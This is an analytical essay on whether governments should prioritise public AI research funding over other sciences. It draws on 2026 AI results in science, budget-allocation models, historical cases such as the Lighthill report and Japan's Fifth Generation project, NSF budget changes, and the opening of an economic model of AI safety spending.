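A more convincing worry is that a country that gets all its AI from abroad could lose access in a dispute. Being able to read foreign research papers would not replace a service that its hospitals or army relied on. But spending at home does not always end this dependence. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories", very large AI computing centres, at a total cost of €30 billion. Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid to catch up* that only about €1 billion was committed and that the chips would still be American.

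### A "CERN for AI"

The most ambitious proposals are for a large public laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European governments fund together. *CERN for AI*, a report by the think tank International Center for Future Generations, put the cost at €30–35 billion over three years. The laboratory would mainly work on making AI trustworthy, by trying several lines of research at once. The money would also have to pay for enough computing power to make the laboratory competitive.

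That comes to €10–12 billion a year, nearly as much as all of Horizon Europe. In *EU needs a CERN moment*, Pataki and Reddel defend the price by arguing that Europe could otherwise miss the next technology boom, as they say it missed the last one. Even if they are right about the danger, they would still have to show that one big laboratory is a better answer than grants, training or shared computers.

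One weakness of the comparison with CERN is that a public AI laboratory would have to compete with technology companies for staff. CERN has little commercial competition for its specialists because no company builds giant particle accelerators to sell the discoveries. Goolsbee's finding suggests that some of the AI laboratory's budget would go on higher pay for people who already work in AI.

Supporters of a CERN for AI have mostly complained that governments are doing too little. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, promised €20 billion of EU money as part of a €200 billion AI investment plan, and presented part of it as a CERN for AI. *The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, says the Commission's efforts fall far short of what is needed and demands a single research centre for the whole continent. The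 Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore reports on a manifesto for a leaner centre, whose signatories include the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the mathematician Cédric Villani, and notes that earlier attempts never had CERN's political weight.

On 2 December 2026 seven countries, including France, Germany and Italy, joined the Commission in launching a much smaller version, the European Future AI Initiative. Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), a statement from the French president's office, describes it as a laboratory that combines public computing capacity with private investment. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that it will be a non-profit and that private partners have promised €800 million over five years. That is €160 million a year, less than a sixtieth of what the think tank wanted, not counting the public computing time.

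The new laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027 and will work on frontier models, so that Europe relies less on American and Chinese suppliers, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. That aim is about national advantage, but the laboratory could also do research that companies neglect if it publishes its methods and lets outside academics use its computers. If it mainly builds another general-purpose model for European businesses, it will use public computers for the kind of AI work that private investors are keenest to fund.

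## Does AI research speed up other sciences?

AI already speeds up parts of other sciences, mostly where data are plentiful or answers are easy to check. This is a good reason to fund its use in those fields, but a weaker reason to prioritize public AI research. Companies produced the best-known results of 2026, and some of those results depended on data that publicly funded scientists had gathered over decades.

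### The multiplier argument

The strongest argument for funding AI research ahead of other sciences is that they could benefit from its results, so it does not really compete with them. A better telescope helps astronomers, but a better way to find patterns in data could also help biologists, chemists and weather forecasters.

The gain can be small and still be valuable. The US government spends roughly $200 billion a year on research and development. If AI made all of that work 1 per cent more productive, the country would get as much research as if it had spent another $2 billion:

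$200 billion × 0.01 = $2 billion a year

The government spent about $4.2 billion on AI research in 2025. If that one year of spending produced a lasting 1 per cent gain, it would pay for itself in just over two years.

Spillovers would make the public benefit larger than $2 billion, but that is true of any extra $2 billion of research, so they are not a reason to favour AI over other research.

The calculation depends on AI helping all the research in the budget. The defence department had 62 per cent of the research money in the president's request for 2026. If AI helped only the research funded by the other 38 per cent (about $76 billion), a 1 per cent gain in productivity would be worth $760 million a year. That research would have to become 2.6 per cent more productive for the gain to be worth $2 billion.

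The benefit of public funding also depends on what would have happened without it. If a public laboratory invents a tool that a company would have released two years later, the laboratory deserves credit for only two years of gains, or $4 billion, no matter how long people use the tool.

Finally, the total benefit to other sciences depends on how much funding they still have. If the government takes $2 billion a year from other fields to pay for the AI research, a 1 per cent gain on their remaining $198 billion is worth $1.98 billion, slightly less than they lost.

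### Mathematics and computer science

The most dramatic results of 2026 were in mathematics. In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts a day later because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven.

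On the same day, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Scott Aaronson (2026) discusses in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture concerns how close a fast method can come to the best answer on many optimization problems. In November, the company solved what Sophie Huiberts (2026) calls the two big open problems in optimization (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One was to find an efficient method for linear programming whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

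Airlines and factories use linear programming to plan schedules. The new method has a better worst-case guarantee, but existing software may still be faster on ordinary problems, so other fields may not benefit directly.

Mathematics suits AI because it requires no experiments. About 45 per cent of OpenAI's October papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project (2026) in *...and the proof is checked in Lean*.

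How much this contributes to the $2 billion depends on mathematics' share of the budget. If mathematics and theoretical computer science made up 1 per cent of federal research, AI would have to double their output to produce the whole gain from those fields alone. That no longer seems far-fetched, but it would do little for cancer research.

### Protein design

Proteins that bind to a chosen target can be a starting point for medicines. In November 2026 OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could design such proteins using reasoning and code.

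*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an experiment in which GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins to fit five targets. Specialized biology models then supplied the sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of a protein, and helped choose which designs to test. Of the 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound their targets, including at least one for each target.

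In the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialized protein-design model, 19 per cent of the designs tested bound to their targets. At that rate a laboratory needs about five tests to find a protein that binds, compared with about nine for OpenAI's designs. The comparison is rough because the success rate depends on the targets.

OpenAI's models did better when they started from proteins that already worked. They rewrote the binding parts of six nanobodies, which are small antibody-like proteins, and 128 of the 182 new versions (70 per cent) bound. In a similar test with five antibodies used as treatments, 179 of 272 altered fragments (66 per cent) still bound.

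These results show that a general-purpose model can now do useful work in biology, but not yet that it does so better than a specialized tool. OpenAI's newest internal model beat RFdiffusion on a computer test of design, by 43.7 per cent to 27.8 per cent, though no laboratory has confirmed that result yet.

### Hurricane forecasts

Hurricane forecasting is a better example of AI beating the older methods of another science, because forecasters can compare each prediction with the actual storm. Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026) describes a model that can give an extra day of warning. *WeatherNext*, a newsletter post that reprints the paper's abstract, compares the gain in accuracy to a decade of earlier progress. *熱帯低気圧をAIで予報する*, Nature's Japanese summary of the paper, adds that the model uses coarser data than conventional high-resolution models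 and costs less to run.

The model has also done well on new storms. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, compared its forecasts up to 6 September with those of the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's forecasts of a storm's path five days ahead were up to 30 per cent better than the official ones. Its forecasts of storm strength were only as good as the official ones, and a tool that blends several models did better than both.

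DeepMind's AI model also predicted the path of Hurricane Isaias in October better than conventional models did. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models first forecast a path towards Louisiana, while DeepMind's correctly forecast the western Florida Panhandle. The Hurricane Center's blended forecast was more accurate about the storm's strength. People at the center still turn these predictions into warnings, partly because a model's forecast can change every six hours, which is too often for evacuation orders to follow.

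All these results came from private laboratories, but public bodies do this kind of research too. Lowry told Meszaros that the two most accurate AI weather models so far were DeepMind's and one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which European governments fund together. The European model made storms look far too weak, but in August its developers introduced a correction that cut the error by two-thirds in tests on the 2025 season.

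The National Hurricane Center got much of the benefit of DeepMind's model without paying to develop it, and Google has since released the model openly. This complicates the multiplier argument, because AI made a public service more productive but a company paid for the AI research.

### The data that companies did not gather

Public money paid for much of the data that Google DeepMind's storm-forecasting model learned from. The company used nearly 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and the records of nearly 5,000 storms. The storm records came from an international archive called IBTrACS. *DaYu-TC* (2026), a paper on another AI system for forecasting storms, lists a US government agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, as the archive's publisher. Much of the atmospheric data came from the European Centre's reconstruction of past weather.

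A company can buy more chips next year, but it cannot go back and measure a storm from 1985.

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, similarly learned from structures that biologists had worked out by experiment, often with public grants. OpenAI's mathematical model presumably learned from papers and textbooks by academics, many of them on public salaries, though nobody wrote those as training data.

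That history is not enough to decide how to spend additional funding. One more season adds little to the existing collection of nearly 5,000 storm records, but new observations still matter because a forecasting model has to start from the current weather, which satellites and aircraft help measure. If a government paid for AI by flying fewer of them, its forecasts could get worse even if its model improved.

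In fields with few measurements, new data could be more useful than a better model. For example, nobody can train a system to predict how an unstudied soil microbe behaves.

### More papers on fewer topics

The evidence so far comes from a few famous successes, which may not be typical. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) is much broader. The version later published in *Nature* covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in six fields, including biology, medicine and physics. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI and had experts check a sample. The model identified about 311,000 such papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

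Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. If AI caused the whole difference in the number of papers, the gain would be about 200 per cent, and the 1 per cent used in the calculation would be far too low.

But scientists who take up AI may be more ambitious or better funded than their colleagues, and would then publish more even without AI. Hao and colleagues still found the advantage when they compared scientists with similar early careers, though they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish the cause.

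The AI papers also covered a narrower range of topics. The team placed every paper on a kind of map, with papers on similar subjects close together, and measured how far each batch of papers spread across it. Batches of AI papers spread 4.63 per cent less than batches of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited each other 22 per cent less often, which suggests that researchers were working on the same popular problem without engaging much with each other.

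A difference of 4.63 per cent is small, and it does not measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Science loses topics only if AI draws people or money away from other work, not if AI users write extra papers while everyone else carries on as before.

The narrowing probably comes from differences in available data, and this cause matters more to a funder than the size of the narrowing. Hao and colleagues found that a topic's popularity and funding priority had almost nothing to do with how much AI its researchers used, while the amount of available data seemed to matter a great deal. Money for AI would therefore mostly help fields that already have good data, which weakens the claim that it helps every field. Questions about the origins of natural phenomena, where data are often scarce, could receive less attention.

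Teams that used AI were also smaller, averaging about 5.6 members compared with 6.9 for other teams, mainly because they had fewer junior scientists. Needing fewer people per paper could be a real saving, but it could also leave junior scientists with fewer places to learn the job. Those who did use AI were more likely to go on to lead their own projects.

Most of this evidence concerns older kinds of AI. The early data on large language models show the same pattern, but a system that can plan its own research might spread into neglected topics more easily than one that needs a large dataset.

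### More papers than people can check

Publishing more papers is useful only if other people can find and check the good ones. arXiv is a website where researchers in physics, mathematics, computer science and other fields post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions roughly doubled over the first eight years, then doubled again in only two.

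The September 2026 papers led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five submissions. On 1 October arXiv therefore limited everyone to two submissions a month. Boboris called the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to do about AI tools. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

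Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time volunteer moderators can spare. Even rejected papers count towards it, and someone who uses AI to run analyses overnight may have more than two good results in a month. The complaint is fair, since the limit blocks a good third paper as well as a bad one, but lifting it would not give the moderators more time.

The number of papers is a poor measure of productivity for the multiplier argument. It is implausible that physicists and mathematicians learned twice as much in September 2026 as in September 2024. If checking has become the slowest step, a funder might get more from paying for reviewers, or for software that helps them, than from paying for a tool that writes papers faster. Computer-checked proofs solve part of this problem for mathematics, but a computer cannot identify which of 722 manuscripts are worth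 reading.

### When experiments set the pace

In other fields the slowest step is an experiment or a trial. In *AI won't fix a broken system*, Requarth borrows a comparison with a motorway, where extra lanes do not help if the queue is at the toll booth.

Suppose a new drug takes two years to design and eight to test. If AI makes the design four times faster, the whole process takes eight and a half years instead of ten. Even if the design took no time, patients would still wait eight years.

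The best reply is that AI can improve the drug candidates that enter trials. Suppose one drug in ten passes its trials. If AI picked better candidates and one in five passed, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, although each trial would take as long as before. That would be worth far more than the 18 months saved on design.

It is too early to say whether AI will do this. Binding to a target is one of the first tests a drug has to pass, and most of what can go wrong in a patient comes later. OpenAI's 10.9 per cent therefore measures how much laboratory work its designs save, and is only weak evidence about trials.

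### Paying for AI or paying for its use

People who make the multiplier argument tend to conflate research on AI itself with help for scientists who want to use it. The White House's $5 billion pledge is for helping scientists use AI.

Suppose a country has 100 research groups, each spending $10 million a year, and 20 of them use an AI tool that cuts their costs by 10 per cent. For the same money, the government can either fund AI research that raises the saving to 15 per cent or help 40 more groups use the existing tool.

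| Choice | Groups using the tool | Saving per group | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 20 | $1 million | $20 million |
| Better tool | 20 | $1.5 million | $30 million |
| Wider use | 60 | $1 million | $60 million |

Wider use is clearly the better choice here. If all 100 groups already had the tool, the better version would add $50 million and wider use would add nothing. So AI research becomes the better choice as more scientists use existing tools, provided that companies would not have improved those tools anyway.

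That condition is currently hard to meet for general-purpose models, which companies are improving very quickly, but easier to meet for data. OpenAI is unlikely to survey the deep ocean, and a university that does so adds to oceanography even if no one trains a model on the results.

Public funding for AI research may also have longer-term benefits. Publicly funded scientists worked on neural networks decades before companies could sell them, and similar work today might produce the tools of the 2040s. This is a good reason to keep funding basic AI research, but the same could be said of basic research in physics or biology. These possible long-term benefits do not support the promise that AI research will quickly help every other field.

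Some AI research would help other sciences but have trouble finding a private buyer. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told Meszaros that forecasters are a little uncomfortable not knowing why the DeepMind model is right. A company can sell an accurate forecast without explaining it, but a scientist who wants to learn how hurricanes work needs the explanation.

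## What other fields lose when AI is put first

When a research budget is fixed, extra money for AI has to come from other fields. The country loses overall if that money would have done more good in those fields, which is more likely because companies spend heavily on AI. Governments and their advisers have also misjudged which lines of AI research would succeed, though the famous cases are less clear-cut than their reputations suggest.

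### How to divide a fixed budget

Suppose a government splits its research money between AI and medicine. Another $1 million would produce $2 million of benefits in AI or $3 million in medicine, so moving $1 million from AI to medicine adds $1 million of benefits. The gain shrinks as more money moves, because the best medical projects are already funded and the cuts reach better AI projects. The government should stop moving money when another dollar would produce the same benefit in either field.

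The same rule applies with many fields. Funding should be divided so that the next dollar would do equal good in every field. The only exception is a field whose first dollar would do less good than the next dollar elsewhere, and that field should get nothing.

An invented example shows how private money changes the answer. A government has 100 units of money for research. The value of AI research is 3 ln(public plus private AI money), and the value of all other research is ln(its money). Because ln is the natural logarithm, each doubling of the money adds the same amount of value, and the 3 makes a doubling worth three times as much in AI as elsewhere.

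With a logarithm, the value of the next unit is the field's weight (3 or 1) divided by the money it already has. If the government gives AI an amount A and companies spend P on it, the next unit does equally well in both places when

3 ÷ (A + P) = 1 ÷ (100 − A)

which gives

A = (300 − P) ÷ 4

| Private AI money | Public money for AI | Public money for other research | Value of the next unit |
|---|---|---|---|
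| 0 | 75 | 25 | 0.040 |
| 200 | 25 | 75 | 0.013 |
| 300 | 0 | 100 | 0.010 |

AI is equally valuable in all three rows, and in each it receives three quarters of combined public and private funding. The government only tops up company spending to reach that share. If it ignored the 200 that companies spend and gave AI 75, the next unit of funding would do almost four times as much good in other research as in AI.

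Private money in other fields has the opposite effect. Drug companies, for example, pay for a lot of medical research. If companies spent 200 on AI and 40 on everything else, AI's share of the public money would rise from 25 to 55.

### Does company money do the same work?

The example assumes that a dollar of company spending is as useful as a dollar of government spending, and its answer depends heavily on this assumption. The four technology companies plan up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, about 3.85 times what the US government spent on all research in 2025. If the government's money is the 100 units, the companies' money is 385 units, and the example would give AI no public funding.

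But most of that money is not for research. If only 1 per cent of it replaces public research, it counts as about 4 units, and AI should get 74. The weight of 3 is invented, so neither number is a recommendation. Still, whether company spending justifies cutting public AI research depends on how much of that research it replaces.

Public money could instead pay only for AI research that companies neglect, such as independent tests. Company spending would then not change the value of the public work. If the neglected research had the full weight of 3, AI should get 75 however much companies spent, but that weight is generous because companies do a lot of the valuable research themselves. If the neglected research had a weight of only 1, AI should get 50.

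Company spending might even make public research more valuable. In the University of Chicago's *Federal budget cuts threaten to decimate America’s AI superiority*, Rebecca Willett and Henry Hoffmann argue that federal money pays for early, risky work and private money develops what succeeds. They trace ChatGPT to university research funded by NSF. If company spending doubled the value of public AI research to 6 ln(A), AI should get about 86.

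Willett and Hoffmann work on AI at a university, so they have a stake in public funding for it. Their history mostly covers research done before companies had hundreds of billions to spend. It supports public funding only for the part of AI research that is still too far from a product to interest a company.

### Weinberg's criteria

No government knows the true value of each field's next dollar, so officials have to use rougher guides. In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (Weinberg, 1963), Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, proposed five tests for a field that wants large sums of public money:

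- Is it ready for rapid progress?
- Are its scientists good?
- Does it serve a worthwhile technology?
- Does it help neighbouring sciences?
- Does it serve human welfare or other social values?

Only specialists can answer the first two questions. Weinberg thought that the other three mattered more and that specialists were bad at answering them. A panel of oceanographers will find that oceanography needs more money, so he wanted scientists from neighbouring fields on every panel.

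Weinberg gave molecular biology an A+ for its help to other sciences. He rated high-energy physics poorly, though it had superb people and plenty to do, because its discoveries seemed remote from the rest of science and from human needs. In his view, its greatest drawback was that it kept talented people from other fields.

He also gave high marks to nuclear energy, his own field, while admitting he was biased. He thought a tenth of the effort going into crewed spaceflight could produce reactors with an almost unlimited fuel supply within 10 or 15 years. More than 60 years later, such reactors supply very little of the world's electricity.

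AI in 2026 would do well on most of these tests. It is advancing quickly, its researchers are excellent, and it helps other sciences where data are plentiful. Its social merit is harder to judge because it depends on how much good and how much harm AI does.

High grades on Weinberg's tests would still not show that AI needs more public money. He was comparing fields that relied on the government, so the tests do not measure whether a field already has other funding. They also rate the field as a whole rather than the benefit of giving it more money. Weinberg did consider that benefit for molecular biology. He thought that a lack of money was not holding the field back, so he wanted to pay for more students and research fellows. The same reasoning favours training over project grants in AI if researchers are scarce.

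His worry about panels applies to AI too. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission that wanted $32 billion a year for AI research. Its members may have been right, but the biologists and chemists competing for the same money would have been better placed to judge what AI could do for them.

Bromley (2003), who had been science adviser to the first President Bush, described the same problem in *What Criteria Should Be Used to Establish Funding Priorities?* He found reports on the state of a field less useful than he had hoped, because enthusiasts wrote them and everything in them sounded worthy of more money. He suggested scoring each field from 1 to 10 on six questions and adding up the scores. The totals rank the fields but don't determine how to divide a budget, since a field that scores 50 may not have a better use for the next dollar than one that scores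 40.

### Which fields are waiting for AI?

Victor Weisskopf, the head of the particle physics centre CERN, objected to the low rating for high-energy physics. In *Two Open Letters* (Weisskopf and Weinberg), published in 1964, he argued that most scientists had little use for relativity either, yet its insight into space and time would have justified even more effort than high-energy physics was receiving. Weinberg replied that relativity had cost little, and that quantum mechanics was a better comparison. In 1926 the lack of a theory of the atom was holding up progress across physical science, but he saw few fields whose progress depended on results from high-energy physics.

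A good way to judge claims that AI deserves priority because it helps every science is to ask what each field is waiting for. Biologists who needed the shapes of proteins were waiting for something like AlphaFold. A company running an eight-year drug trial is mostly waiting for patients' results, and a better model will not make them arrive much sooner.

In a sequel, Weinberg argued that applied research should compete with other ways of reaching the same goal, not with basic science. A weather agency would then weigh an AI forecasting model against more satellites, and neither would take money from astronomy. Much of AI for science would no longer compete with other fields for money, but it would still compete with them for people, as Weinberg admitted, because an engineer who builds one project is unavailable for another.

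### Polanyi's case against central choice

Weinberg wanted governments to choose better between sciences, but the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought no central authority could make these choices well. Polanyi (1962), in *The Republic of Science*, compared research to a giant jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. If each helper works alone on a share of the pieces, few will fit together. If one person directs everybody, the group can do no better than that person. The fastest method is to let all the helpers watch the puzzle and add a piece whenever they see a chance.

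Polanyi also thought the practical benefits of science were impossible to predict. In January 1945 he and the philosopher Bertrand Russell were asked on a BBC programme about the technical uses of relativity. Neither could think of any, although Einstein had published the theory 40 years earlier. The atomic bomb exploded a few months later, and Polanyi regarded it as an application of Einstein's equation relating mass and energy.

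Polanyi's evidence against planning is weaker. In 1945 a British funding committee asked the Royal Society to list neglected subjects that deserved more support. Polanyi helped write the list for chemistry and found it vague and trivial, and universities seem to have ignored the results. He concluded that a central authority cannot improve on what scientists do by themselves. But he was generalizing from one exercise, run by committees that had no money to hand out.

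Polanyi wanted money to move from exhausted fields to what he called the "growing points" of science, as judged by scientists, rather than be split equally among fields. AI is clearly a growing point, so his argument is compatible with a large increase in AI funding. But he opposed a government choosing the field in advance, so a White House list of favoured technologies does not fit his ideal. American agencies come fairly close to it when they spend more on AI than they planned because they receive more good proposals.

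A growing point is harder to recognize when companies are paying so much for AI skills. Polanyi took a rising number of distinguished scientists in a subject as a sign that it deserved more support, but in AI some of them may have come for the salaries or the computers. He said research money could be public or private as long as it followed scientific opinion, but company money usually follows expected profit.

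### The Lighthill report

Britain's experience in the 1970s is the best-known example of a government funder turning against AI. The Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers. *Brain boxes* (Bushell, 2025) explains that the council feared the field was not delivering what it had promised. It asked the mathematician James Lighthill for an outsider's opinion. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) reports that the council steered Lighthill at the outset, so his report was less independent than it appeared. Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems.

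The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains Lighthill's survey of AI and replies from other scientists. After two months of reading and discussion, Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He supported automation for specific tasks and computer models of the brain. He was scathing about the third part, work meant to connect the other two, which he called building robots. It included programs that used language or solved problems in simplified worlds of toy blocks.

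His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". A program with 10 options at each step has 100 possible sequences after two steps and 10 billion after ten. Faster computers therefore help much less than one might expect, unless the program can ignore most of the options.

Bushell reports that British funding for basic AI research dried up quickly. According to an introduction to the *Lighthill Report*, the loss of confidence lasted almost a decade, until a new research programme followed a review in 1982.

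Many of Lighthill's judgements were sound. He reported a general view that no system able to learn from a large body of knowledge would arrive in the twentieth century, and none with anything like today's abilities did. He also saw some value in studying neural networks as models of the brain, so he did not reject the approach that eventually succeeded. But he thought computers were nowhere near recognizing handwriting, which phones now do routinely.

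Lighthill's biggest mistake was to expect AI to split into separate specialities, each attached to its own application. Instead, a single model can now write software, prove theorems and help design proteins. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied that the work Lighthill condemned was basic research into the general principles of intelligent behaviour, and that applied work would suffer without it. Sutherland was right that those principles were worth seeking, though few of the programs he defended led to today's models.

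The effect of the cuts is hard to judge because nobody knows what the British researchers would have discovered, or what other scientists did with the money. According to Agar's notes, Lighthill claimed in 1982 that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish by changing how the university organized it. That year, two other reviewers recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities.

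People who want more money for AI can fairly cite this case as a warning against neglecting the field. It is also a warning against letting one short survey, whether critical or enthusiastic, influence a field for a decade.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

While Britain was recovering from its cuts, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry invested heavily in AI. According to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993), the ministry spent ¥54.15 billion (about $417 million) between 1982 and 1992 and employed around 100 young engineers. They built computers that carried out many operations at once and reasoned by applying logical rules.

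Bibel (1992) judged the project an "outstanding success" in an official assessment, the *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. The engineers had shown that logic could serve as a common basis for designing machines and software, and that running operations in parallel brought enormous gains. However, Bibel was the kind of judge Weinberg warned about, as he had shared the project leader's vision since 1979 and had given an invited lecture at the project's first conference.

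Critics complained that the project produced no commercial results. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that it was never meant to, because its purpose was basic research to benefit the whole world. That defence is reasonable, but it means the project should be judged by what later researchers could build on it. By that standard it was half right. Parallel computing became essential to AI, although today's AI chips do not descend from the Japanese machines. Logical rules did not become the basis of the leading models, which learn from examples.

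Another evaluator, Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the plan was the most valuable part of the project. Its organizers gathered information from the best people in the world, built a consensus about the future and passed it on to Japanese industry. But relying on consensus was also a weakness, because experts in 1982 favoured logic over neural networks, which later overtook it.

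Polanyi's system might not have done better, since it also relies on expert opinion. He accepted that scientists would sometimes suppress original work by mistake. To avoid repeating the Japanese error, a funder has to support some researchers who most of their colleagues think are wrong, whether it funds them through a central plan or ordinary grants.

### Where neural networks came from

Modern AI builds on a lot of research that was not funded as AI. In an essay for the Technology Policy Institute, Wallsten traces reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to the psychologist B. F. Skinner's experiments with animals. He also connects the design of today's language models to research on human thinking dating back to the nineteenth century. Werbos, an economic researcher, ran an NSF programme that supported work leading towards modern AI.

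Weinberg's criteria would not have favoured these fields. In 1963 he liked the behavioural sciences for their relevance to human life, but he doubted that behavioural scientists knew how to attack their most important problems, and he was glad that they were spending so little.

Wallsten's history is a good reason not to assume that AI funding is the only way to advance AI. As an argument about the size of budgets, it is biased by hindsight, because it includes the research that led to a success but not the psychology grants that led nowhere. The same reasoning can also support funding AI research, which may unexpectedly lead to something in another field.

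Uncertainty by itself also does not mean that every field should get an equal share. In the example with no private money, suppose AI's weight is equally likely to be 1 or 5. The average is still 3, so the split with the highest expected value still gives AI 75.

Because some cuts are hard to reverse, a government that is unsure of its priorities should change research budgets gradually and be most careful with the fields that would be hardest to rebuild. In most fields, including AI, a government that gives too little one year can give more the next. But a laboratory that closes may lose staff who never come back, and a gap in a long series of measurements is permanent.

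### Who lost money at the National Science Foundation

Between 2024 and 2026, NSF increased funding for its technology directorate by 46 per cent, from $618 million to $901 million, and cut funding for six older directorates by 16 per cent, or $860 million. Its research total was the same in both years. These figures come from Widder, a longtime advocate for the agency.

| Part of NSF | Change, 2024 to 2026 |
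|---|---|
| Technology, innovation and partnerships | +46% |
| Engineering | −17% |
| Geosciences (without polar research) | −22% |
| Biology | −27% |
| Social sciences | −40% |

All six older directorates fell more than 5 per cent below their 2024 levels, although Congress had said that none should. NSF also ended its postdoctoral fellowships for Earth scientists. Its leaders have told staff that they will dissolve the social sciences directorate, which pays for some of the research on human behaviour that Wallsten wants to protect.

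Suppose the value of each field grows with the logarithm of its budget, and the 2024 split was right, meaning the next dollar would have done equal good in every field. Biology now has 73 per cent of its 2024 budget and the technology directorate has 146 per cent, so the next dollar would do twice as much good in biology as in the directorate (1.46 ÷ 0.73 = 2). The new split could be right only if the old one was badly wrong or the opportunities changed a great deal in two years.

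These figures are weak evidence that AI in particular is taking funding from other sciences. The technology directorate began with programmes that help small businesses and turn research into products, and by law 41 per cent of its 2025 budget went to small businesses. The older directorates that lost money include computing, which supports a lot of academic AI research, so AI researchers may have lost funding too.

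Measuring from 2024 also makes the directorate's growth look larger, because its budget had just fallen sharply from about $880 million in 2023. The 2026 figure is only about 2 per cent higher than the 2023 one. The shift is clearer over a longer period. Since 2021 the directorate's programmes have grown by 144 per cent, while the six older directorates have shrunk by 17 per cent before adjusting for inflation.

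Apart from what the technology directorate gained, most of the money that the older directorates lost went to polar research, administration and a fund for activities that cross several fields. *Science* magazine's sources at NSF suspected that some was going to X-Labs, a $1.5 billion programme of large contracts run by the technology directorate. NSF has not explained the cuts.

### Would AI bring in new money?

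Supporters of AI funding can reply that the budget is not fixed. Politicians who would never vote for more soil science may vote for AI, and other fields could share in the increase. If AI attracted 20 units of new money and received 15 of them, other fields would gain 5.

Congress made a promise like this in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022. The law authorized $81 billion for NSF over five years, with $20 billion for the new technology directorate and $61 billion for everything else. But an authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to provide the money in a separate appropriation. For 2026, the law authorized $17.8 billion and Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, slightly less than half.

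The promise was kept for one year. In 2023 Congress gave NSF about $1 billion more, and the agency put roughly half of it into the technology directorate. Most of the older directorates received increases of 3 to 5 per cent over two years, which was less than inflation. Congress cut the agency's budget in 2024.

Widder (2026) reports in *Hard Times at the National Science Foundation* that Congress authorized a doubling of NSF's budget four times in 20 years, but none of the doublings happened. After inflation, the agency's 2026 budget is almost the same as in 2006. NSF still had to carry out the new duties in those laws and pay for them out of money it already had.

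NSF might have received even less without a popular technology mission, and a flat total does not rule this out. A fashionable technology can also attract new money, as semiconductors did when Congress provided funds for the industry in the 2022 law itself.

The White House's $5 billion for AI in science does not meet that standard, because it comes out of existing budgets. The $150 million that Congress provided for preparing scientific data does, but it is only 3 per cent as large.

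## How much to spend on making AI safe

Governments probably spend too little on AI safety research, but nobody can say how much would be enough. That depends on how dangerous AI is and how far spending can reduce the danger, and there is almost no evidence on the effect of spending.

The case for safety research is separate from the case for AI research in general. Safety research has to prevent enough harm to justify its cost, but it does not have to speed up other sciences or earn better economic returns than medicine. A government could therefore refuse to put AI ahead of other fields and still have good reason to spend more on safety.

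### Jones's model

The Stanford economist Charles Jones tried to calculate the right amount in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). He started from Covid-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) in lost economic activity to limit a disease with a death rate of around 0.3 per cent. He then asked how much they should give up to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone.

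In the model, people have an income y. They spend x of it on reducing the risk and consume the rest, c. After about ten years, AI causes human extinction with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. People choose x to make this total as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is the benefit of consuming now, V is the value of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and β is a discount because those years come later. Spending on safety lowers the first term and raises the second. The best amount is the one at which another dollar would do equal good either way. If s is the share of income spent on safety, this condition becomes

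s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

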